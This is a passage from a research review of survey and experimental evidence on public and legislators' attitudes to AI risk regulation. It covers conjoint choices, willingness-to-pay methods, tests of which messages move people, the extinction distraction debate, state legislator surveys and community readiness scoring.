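Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and war. A short introduction to each set described benefits and risks at similar length, so that innovation would not seem more abstract than safety.

Safety mattered most. A package was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if its objective was safety instead of innovation. The preferences for rules written by government instead of companies, and for international instead of national rules, were each about a quarter as large. The safety effect was similar in all three fields. For workplace rules, people had no clear preference between government and companies.

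The 12-point gap is much smaller than the gap in Quinnipiac's poll (86% to 9%), partly because both packages had the same objective in about 43% of the pairs, so safety couldn't affect the choice. If p is the share who chose the safety package in the other 57%, then 0.57 × (2p − 1) = 0.12, which makes p about 0.6. So when people had to choose between safety and innovation, they split roughly 60 to 40.

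That is still far from 86 to 9, and probably closer to how people would divide over a real bill. This experiment presented innovation as a benefit, whereas Quinnipiac only mentioned that development might slow. People who chose innovation weren't necessarily against regulation, since every package was a form of regulation and even the less popular features got average ratings above the middle of the scale. Inattention may have brought the result a little closer to even. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and respondents chose the first package 56% of the time, though neither problem favored safety or innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among those who passed the check.

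The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. In China it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072), but it was when the researchers dropped the weights that adjust the sample to match the population. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may value growth from technology more. That would fit the high share of people in China who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products.

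Countries differed more over who should be in charge. People in China, Germany, Britain and the US preferred government rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. International rules were popular in five of the seven countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. China and the US are the two leading AI powers, and a treaty on advanced AI would need their consent most. The American result is consistent with Fathom's finding that support for cooperation falls when it means ceding control.

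Respondents who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, chose safety more often. Left-right ideology made little difference. But people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller for them than for people with none of these advantages. This comparison was exploratory; the researchers hadn't planned it in advance. If officials resemble this group, they may give safety less weight than their voters do.

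None of the three features involved a cost to the respondent. A person could choose safety nine times without paying more tax or losing income, so the experiment measures which goals people prefer but not what they would pay for them. The safety goal was also broad, covering AI harms at work, in policing and in war, but it did not mention extinction.

Researchers could fix the first problem by adding a tax as a fourth feature. In an invented example, if a safety objective raised a package's chance of winning by 12 points and every extra $10 of yearly tax lowered it by 2 points, people would value the objective at about $60 a year, because a $60 tax would offset the 12-point gain. Energy researchers already include money as a feature in such experiments. In *Heterogeneity in Public’s Preferences for Wind and Solar Farms Development*, Dang, Badole and colleagues included financial compensation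 in choices about energy projects in the northeastern US and found that households favored the projects more when subsidies reduced their electricity bills.

### Voting on a stated charge

In a contingent valuation survey, the researcher describes a policy, states what it would cost each household and asks whether the respondent would vote for it. Economists developed the method for things that have no market price, such as clean air or a historic building. *Conservation or deterioration in heritage sites?* (2019) explains that this yes-or-no format suits decisions about whether to accept a specific proposal, and connects it to economists' work on reducing the free-rider problem.

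Researchers give each respondent a cost at random. Support should fall as the cost rises, and a common way to describe the fall is the logistic curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·t)))

Here P(yes) is the probability that a person votes yes, and t is the cost to her household. The parameter a determines how popular the policy would be if it were free, and b determines how quickly support falls with each extra dollar. When t equals a/b, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so half of the people would pay at least a/b, which is the median willingness to pay.

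If a = 2 and b = 0.02 (invented numbers) for a yearly tax to fund AI inspectors, the median is 2 ÷ 0.02 = $100. At $50, 73% would vote yes, and at $200, 12% would. Even at no cost, 12% would vote no, perhaps because they distrust inspectors or think AI is safe enough.

A flat charge should win a vote if it is below the median, so a $90 tax would pass and a $110 tax would fail. An economist deciding whether the policy is worth its total cost would want the average, which reflects how much each person values the policy. With these numbers, the average is about $106 if no one places a negative value on the policy. In real surveys, the average can be several times the median because a few people name very large sums or would vote yes at any price.

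### Whether people would really pay

Survey respondents can feel public-spirited by voting yes without having to pay. Economists call the resulting exaggeration hypothetical bias, and measure it by comparing what one group says it would pay with what a similar group actually pays. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet reviewed 29 of these experiments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. A 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues found a median factor of only 1.35, because a few studies with very large gaps had raised the average. The invented median of $100 would shrink to about $74 if it were inflated by a factor of 1.35, or to about $33 if it were inflated by a factor of three.

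Real money can remove the exaggeration if people have no reason to misstate what something is worth to them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an auction that meets this condition. Participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. A computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the chance at that price, not at their bid. If the chance is worth 25 cents to someone, her best bid is 25, because a bid of 40 could make her pay 35 and a bid of 10 could make her miss a price of 15. But experimenters can't use this auction for the risk of extinction, because nobody can sell one participant a safer world and leave the next one without it.

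A binding vote is a better comparison for a policy that covers everyone. The economist Robert Johnston surveyed residents of a Rhode Island village about paying for a public water supply, and their answers closely matched the results of their actual referendum on it. The residents knew the problem and the price, and expected their answers to matter. A survey about AI inspectors could tell people the price, but few of them would know the problem nearly as well as the villagers knew theirs.

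### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A further objection is that people may put a price on a good cause without considering how much good their money would do. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migratory birds drowned. One group heard that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group would pay 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

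Critics of contingent valuation concluded that such answers aren't prices. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that people were buying moral satisfaction, and a donor can feel about as good for saving a few birds as for saving many. If so, these surveys show that people care about birds, but not how much to spend on them.

Defenders replied that the study was a poor example. The researchers had stopped shoppers in malls and asked them to name an amount, whereas the best surveys use careful interviews and a vote on a stated charge. Respondents also heard that even the largest group of birds was only about 2% of the population, and the smaller groups less than 1%, so the three benefits may have seemed similar. Richard Carson, an economist who had valued the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill, later reviewed about three dozen studies and found that in most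 of them people were willing to pay more for larger benefits. Exxon had funded much of the critics' research, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to dismiss it.

In 1993 a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government on the dispute. The panel concluded that well-designed surveys could produce estimates reliable enough to be a starting point for assessing damages in court. It wanted researchers to use the referendum format, remind people of their budgets and test whether answers changed with the size of the benefit.

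Carson's reply doesn't fully answer the objection. An increase in payment from $80 to $95 for a hundredfold larger benefit could be statistically significant and still be useless as a guide to spending. The problem could be worse for catastrophic AI risk than for birds. People can picture a dead bird, but hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of human extinction. If one group would pay $100 to lower the risk by one percentage point and another would pay the same amount for a tenth of a point, the survey would show that people want something done but not how much risk reduction they would pay for.

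### A monthly fee for the climate

Climate change is the closest comparison, because it is also a global danger that many people acknowledge in principle. In November 2018, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute and the AP-NORC center found that about seven in ten Americans believed climate change was happening. They also asked about adding a monthly fee to electricity bills to combat it. 57% supported a fee of $1, but 68% opposed a fee of $10, so the median of the highest fee people would support was between those amounts.

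By 2023, only 38% were willing to pay the $1 fee. Household budgets alone don't easily explain why people would refuse to pay so little. Some probably doubted that the money would reduce emissions, or objected on principle to a new charge.

These answers are probably a better guide to public views on AI than the 86% support for safety standards. If Quinnipiac had asked about standards that added $10 a month to everyone's bills, support might also have fallen by half. It might have fallen less, because Americans can regulate a handful of domestic companies without changing how they drive or heat their homes, but we can't know without a survey that names a price.

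### Prices for AI harms

Searches found no published contingent valuation study of catastrophic AI risk, which would ask people how much they would pay to reduce it. Economists have instead calculated how much it would make sense to pay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, for example, bases its calculation on the value that policymakers place on a life. Such figures don't measure what people would agree to pay.

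The University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 American adults, according to its *Data Center Opinion Monitor*. It asked those who opposed a data center in their area or had no opinion how much they would have to be paid to support one, rather than how much they would pay. The university's *Data Center Opinion Project* gives a median of $10,000, while 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. In a town with 5,000 such residents, paying each of them $10,000 would cost the developer $50 million and win over only about half.

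These people would probably pay less than ten thousand dollars to keep a data center away, because people usually demand more to accept a harm than they would pay to prevent it. This is partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. They may also name a high price to bargain or to refuse politely, and the 22% who want over a million dollars are probably refusing. A discount on electricity might not change their minds either. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports polling in which many Americans cared more about effects on community life than about power bills.

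A survey could measure how much people would pay to reduce catastrophic risk by borrowing most of its design from environmental economics. Researchers could describe a national program of AI testing and ask respondents whether they would support it at one of five yearly taxes, chosen at random. Half would be told that the program would lower the chance of catastrophe over 20 years from 2% to 1%, and half that it would lower it from 2% to 1.9%. With 2,000 respondents, each of the ten combinations would get 200 answers and a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Because the reduction to 1% removes ten times as much risk, people who took the numbers seriously should be willing to pay several times as much for it.

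The hardest part would be getting people to believe the scenario. Experts disagree about the size of the risk, so a respondent who thinks it is zero, or 20%, may ignore the stated numbers and vote based on her own estimate. She may also doubt that testing American systems would help if another country built a dangerous one. Researchers could ask about these beliefs after the vote and check whether they explain the answers. Even with those checks, hypothetical bias usually pushes answers up, so a median of $100 would be uncertain and probably too high, but a median near zero would be informative.

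## Experiments on which messages change people's minds

A poll can't show whether a message changes people's minds. If people who have read about AI escaping human control are unusually keen to sign a petition, what they read may have persuaded them, or they may have read it because they were already worried.

An experiment removes the second explanation by assigning the reading at random. Suppose a computer picks 1,000 people at random to read an article and 1,000 others, the control group, to read nothing. The groups should be nearly alike in age, party and previous worries, and even in traits nobody thought to measure. If 30% of the readers then sign a petition and 25% of the control group do, the gap is five points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000), or about 3.9 points. The article therefore probably raised signing by between one and nine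 points.

That estimate applies to one article, read by one group of people on one afternoon. It doesn't show whether the effect would last a month or persist after readers saw a reply from the other side.

### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four randomly chosen messages at a time and asked which one would make them most likely to act and which least likely, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times.

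Messages on jobs scored highest on average. Messages on children also did well, and their scores varied least with wording. Messages on existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them would move people to act, because it had no control group and didn't ask participants to take an action such as signing a petition. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six are effective. If everybody found a message about jobs slightly more moving than one about extinction, the extinction message would lose every direct comparison, even though a campaign could use either with almost the same result.

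People may also be poor at predicting what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore not be the best way to mobilize people.

The paper gives three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death and cling to their existing views when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more readily with things they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

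Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these mechanisms from research on other subjects. Their results fit the first one poorly. Death alone doesn't seem to put people off, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and focus groups kept returning to two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. The ranking doesn't measure whether respondents misjudged exponential growth. The third mechanism, a personal stake, fits better. However, people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages on children and jobs, although many of them have presumably retired. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, in which case a personal stake includes the people someone cares about.

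*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a British trial that came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

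The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which ranked first in the American test and had only a middling score in the British one. This may be partly because the American test had no messages about the environment. The British petition figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest, or how many would have signed without reading anything. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called for eight groups. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and only differences in signing of about six percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

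According to the post, anger was also the only emotion that predicted action. But the lab randomly assigned harms, not anger, so people who already wanted AI regulated may have been both angrier and more willing to sign.

Both the post and the American paper express the hope that campaigns about present harms will lead to safeguards that also work against catastrophe, such as independent audits and testing before release. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such campaigns could instead lead to nothing more than age limits for chatbots. An experiment on messages can't settle which outcome is more likely, because that depends on how legislators respond to the campaigns.

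### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Some critics object instead that extinction messages draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Hanna and Bender, two critics of AI hype, argued in 2023 that speculation about future systems diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. The same year, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*), though they thought serious discussion of actual risks was. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because writers have told such good stories about it, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

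Others are more concerned about who sets the priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they attract investment to the digital economy while people elsewhere bear the injustices. It points to misinformation in Kenya as a harm that predates today's chatbots. It also cites a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and child sexual exploitation material.

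*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, this talk causes hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment needn't mean less attention to present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well be a distraction, but critics would still have to show that fear of extinction made those executives prominent.

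Hoes and Gilardi tested the narrower claim that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about immediate harms. They recruited 10,800 people online in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each study, so they couldn't choose them afterward to fit the results.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares the existential-risk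 group with the control group.

| What participants rated | Month in 2024 | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
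| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they tested 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will usually produce a few flukes.

Five of the six differences for immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception is the drop in May, which was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and didn't recur in the larger June study. Given June's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

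The rating scales may be too crude to capture how people compare dangers. Participants gave existential and immediate harms similar scores for impact, although a catastrophe for humanity would surely be worse than a biased hiring system. They may have scored both high because both sounded bad. Participants could also rate every danger as more worrying at once, whereas the critics' complaint is about attention, which people have to divide among dangers.

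Legislatures and foundations have to divide their attention more strictly than survey participants do, because hearings and grants are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulation, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. An experiment on legislators would test this more directly than one on the public. Swedish newspaper coverage grew more for short-term risks than for long-term ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction crowds out everything else.

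### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at the beginning and end of an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke there about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, discussed arguments and counterarguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions.

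Eighty-nine people answered both times. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

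People who attend an evening talk about a book with that title aren't typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. About 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about global priority, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. We therefore can't infer other people's views from the audience's. The talk might not change other people's views in the same way either, since an hour of it could leave a skeptic unmoved or irritated.

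Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from everything else about the evening. They acknowledge that people may feel pressure to report higher estimates after hearing a speaker argue for them, even on an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 who began would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The pattern by familiarity is also less certain than it looks, because people rated their familiarity only after the event. Someone Soares had just persuaded might well have felt that she'd known very little before.

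Organizers of a popular talk could fix most of this cheaply by drawing lots for the seats and, two weeks later, surveying everyone who applied, including those who didn't get in.

### Petitions, donations and the weeks after

People who change their estimate of AI risk may not act on it, and experiments on other causes show how researchers could measure whether they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments in which AI tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But they were only 6.1 points more likely to direct money they had earned for charity to the organization behind the petition. People are evidently more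 willing to sign a petition for a cause than to direct money to it, even when the money is going to charity anyway.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants received a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate. Conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence, roughly 15 pence more than conversations with professional canvassers did. The paper notes that effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated in such research, so the shifts in opinion that Hoes and Gilardi measured are poor evidence of what anyone would do. Their outcomes included a petition, but their article itself reports no result for it.

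Neither of these two studies was about AI risk, and people part more easily with a pound they received a few minutes ago than with a yearly tax. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial about AI in June 2026. They planned to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology helping them, or an unrelated economics lesson. One outcome is whether people opt in to training in new skills. The registry lists no results. If more people opted in, that would show they took the danger to their jobs seriously, but people who choose to protect themselves through training may see less need for public action.

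Searches found no experiment that tested AI risk messages and then followed people for weeks, which is a serious gap if enthusiasm fades as Downs expected. Researchers could assign people to read about jobs, children, extinction or something unrelated, offer all of them a petition, and contact them again a month later. They would need about 1,250 people in each of the four groups, or 5,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signing from 25% to 30%. They would need more if many people didn't respond the second time.

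### Which determinants have experimental support

Of the factors named in the theories, personal stake has the best support, at least if it includes what happens to one's family or town. Concrete messages also seem to help people arguing in favor of AI. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a randomized survey of 2,004 British adults by the consultancy Teneo, tested arguments for AI and found that a promise of shorter health service waiting times was more powerful than dramatic visions of a transformed society. If concrete messages work for both sides, their success is weak evidence that people accept the underlying case.

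A campaign could also start with problems that affect people personally. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in and ending with catastrophe. This recommendation is based on focus groups held in July and August 2026. Focus groups can suggest a promising order, but only a randomized comparison with other orders would show that the order matters.

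Some evidence suggests that vivid messages are more persuasive, though researchers haven't separated the effect of vividness well from that of subject matter. In the study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports, so campaigners can apparently make a danger vivid before it happens. But a nerve agent is frightening in itself, so the identifiable victim may not be what made the story compelling.

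There is less evidence on how much the messenger matters, although respected endorsers play a large role in Blumer's theory. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI that benefits society. People may be less receptive when scientists ask them to give something up. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, or one of several others, including a magazine article that avoided existential risk. The passages differed in argument and style as well as author, so a difference in response couldn't be attributed to the messenger. Printing the same paragraph under different names would better isolate the messenger's effect.

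The evidence that messages work better when they offer a remedy is indirect. In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to rely on "impact-efficacy" information, roughly how much good a gift would do. The AI raised more than the canvassers, but it may also have been quicker or better informed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the strategy. A much larger study tested 17 approaches to climate messaging on 31,324 Americans. Positive messaging drove collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). That fits the idea that people act when they think acting will help, though a message can be positive without offering a remedy. To test the idea on AI, researchers could give everyone the same account of the danger and tell a random half about a particular bill that would reduce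 it.

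## What legislators and local leaders recognise and act on

Officials set the budgets for any tax money spent on AI safety, so seven town council members can matter more than a shift of several points in a national poll. National polls also include too few officials to show what officials think.

Officials can also be wrong about what their voters want. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed thousands of American politicians and found that in 2014, state legislative politicians from both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were on subjects such as gun control. Officials who made the same mistake about AI would expect less support for regulation than there is. Part of the problem may be whom they listen to, and voters who worry about AI but never contact an official may have no influence at all. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers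 Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their states have the stronger influence.

### An email to every state legislature

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, two political scientists tested what gets legislators' attention. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. A message contained either a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, background on the think tank and a link to its website. Half of the messages emphasized technological competition and the other half ethics.

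One story was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control email, and expert information raised it by 28%. (In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff give 30% for stories.) Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories worked as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party.

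These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control email. If a hypothetical 5% did, and each kind of content went to a third of the offices (about 2,430), then about 122 offices would have responded to the control email, 156 to the expert information and 163 to the stories. The think tank would have gained 41 responses out of about 2,430 offices by using a story instead of the control email. If only 1% had responded to the control email, it would have gained eight.

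Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with little experience of AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most, and some of them meet for only a month a year.

Clicking a link in an email takes far less commitment than voting to spend money, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. To fund an AI inspector, the legislator would have to read the material, agree with it, find a bill to support, persuade a committee and take the money from something else. The control email also gave readers less to click on, so some of the increase in clicks may reflect a more interesting link rather than more interest in AI. Legislators can also be interested in AI policy without accepting AI risk as a problem. For example, one who clicked because of a story about competition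 with China might decide that the state should regulate less.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, came closer to measuring votes in an experiment he described to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature, where he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly assigned four of them to each of about 75 legislators. He could then see how the briefings changed legislators' positions. Researchers could do the same with a bill that funds AI testing, though they would need several legislatures to detect a small or moderate effect.

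### Agreement in general, division over remedies

The same email campaign led to a survey, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) analyzes answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, collected in late 2021 and early 2022. Of these legislators, 96% agreed that AI should be managed carefully, a statement that most of the public also accepts and that is hard to oppose. A more useful finding is that 65% said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

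Fewer legislators supported specific remedies. Only 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, although this was the second most popular proposal, after privacy legislation. At least half of the legislators therefore wanted AI managed carefully but did not support this requirement.

The parties gave similar answers about ethical risks in general and much less similar ones about government regulation, policing and defense:

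| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Risks of automating labor outweigh the benefits | 30% | 18% |

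The question closest to a budget decision was whether to increase the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of this than Democrats. Inspectors and government testers are part of that capacity, so a legislature could agree that AI is risky and still split over whether to hire them.

The sample was small and probably unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas answered. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the 12-point gap between the parties on labor automation has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap on government capacity is unlikely to be (p = 0.002).

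Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators in three states dealt with actual bills. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents in committee disputed that racial bias was a problem, the bill's Republican sponsor emphasized transparency instead. The legislature dropped the bias requirement and unanimously passed a law giving the public access to the software's data and documents. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had been central to drafting the law.

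That same year, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.

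Two Colorado bills show that disputes over AI legislation don't always get worse with time. In 2021, a bill on discrimination by AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Insurers and business groups testified against it, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics did either. The next year, a more demanding bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

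Advocates in these cases looked for the policy area where an AI bill would meet the least resistance, a tactic the study calls subsystem shopping. In Idaho, for example, they presented the bill as a question of government technology use, which divided legislators less than criminal justice did. The study warns that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", because Democrats may accept a notification rule as a step toward stronger regulation while Republicans hope it will prevent that. All of the bills became law, so the cases can't show how often partisanship blocks such bills.

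In American AI policy more generally, official statements about ethics often didn't lead to specific policies, according to Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*. He suggests that the available remedies may not have been technically feasible or compatible with policymakers' values, two of the criteria that proposals have to meet in Kingdon's theory.

Catastrophic risk has some of the features that helped bills win support from both parties in these states. The problem is new, neither party has an established position on it, and academics are prominent among those warning about it. But licensing developers or placing government testers inside companies requires formal regulation and more government capacity, the remedies that divided legislators most. Republicans may have become more willing to accept these remedies since the incidents of 2026, but a survey from 2021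 can't show whether they have.

Local officials were less familiar with AI, at least at first. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Majorities favored government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. Many officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Opinion also depended on how AI would be used. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which local officials from both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters. These studies all predate the dispute over data centers, which has since forced many councils to make a decision about AI.

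### Scoring how ready a community is

The community readiness model tries to measure whether a town has the money, volunteers and knowledge to act, which a survey of its officials doesn't show. Researchers at Colorado State University's Tri-Ethnic Center developed the model in the 1990s to assess whether rural communities were ready to prevent drug and alcohol abuse, according to *Schools’ Readiness for Child Sexual Abuse Prevention Education*, a review of such models. They drew on a psychological theory that people go through stages before changing a habit, and on research into how communities organize.

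The handbook for the method is the Tri-Ethnic Center's *Community Readiness for Community Change* (2014). It tells users to define both the issue and the community narrowly, because a town may be ready to act on underage drinking but not on binge drinking by adults. They then interview at least six key informants, people from different parts of the community who know it well, such as a police officer, a school principal and a pastor. The informants describe what the community thinks and does, not their own opinions. The answers cover five dimensions:

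- Knowledge of efforts: what residents know about existing programs.
- Leadership: how far influential people support action.
- Community climate: how residents feel about the issue and whether they take part.
- Knowledge of the issue: what residents know about its causes and consequences, and how common it is locally.
- Resources: the money, people, time and space available.

Each dimension has its own scale from 1 to 9, with a written description of every level. The scales for community climate and resources run roughly as follows:

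| Level and stage | Community climate | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No awareness | Residents see no cause for concern | None |
| 2. Denial or resistance | It may be a concern, but nobody can or should address it | Very few, and nobody acts to use them |
| 3. Vague awareness | Some see a possible concern, but nobody is motivated to act | Some exist, but people do little to use them |
| 4. Preplanning | Some want action, but only a few take part | Some people look into using them |
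| 5. Preparation | Some take part, for example by attending meetings | People seek grants, donations or volunteers |
| 6. Initiation | Some lead or speak out publicly | The community obtains new resources |
| 7. Stabilization | Some help efforts last, for example by supporting a tax increase | Much of the funding is stable |
| 8. Confirmation or expansion | Most residents strongly support the efforts | People seek support for new efforts as well |
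| 9. Community ownership | Most are highly supportive and demand accountability | Funding is secure and comes from varied sources |

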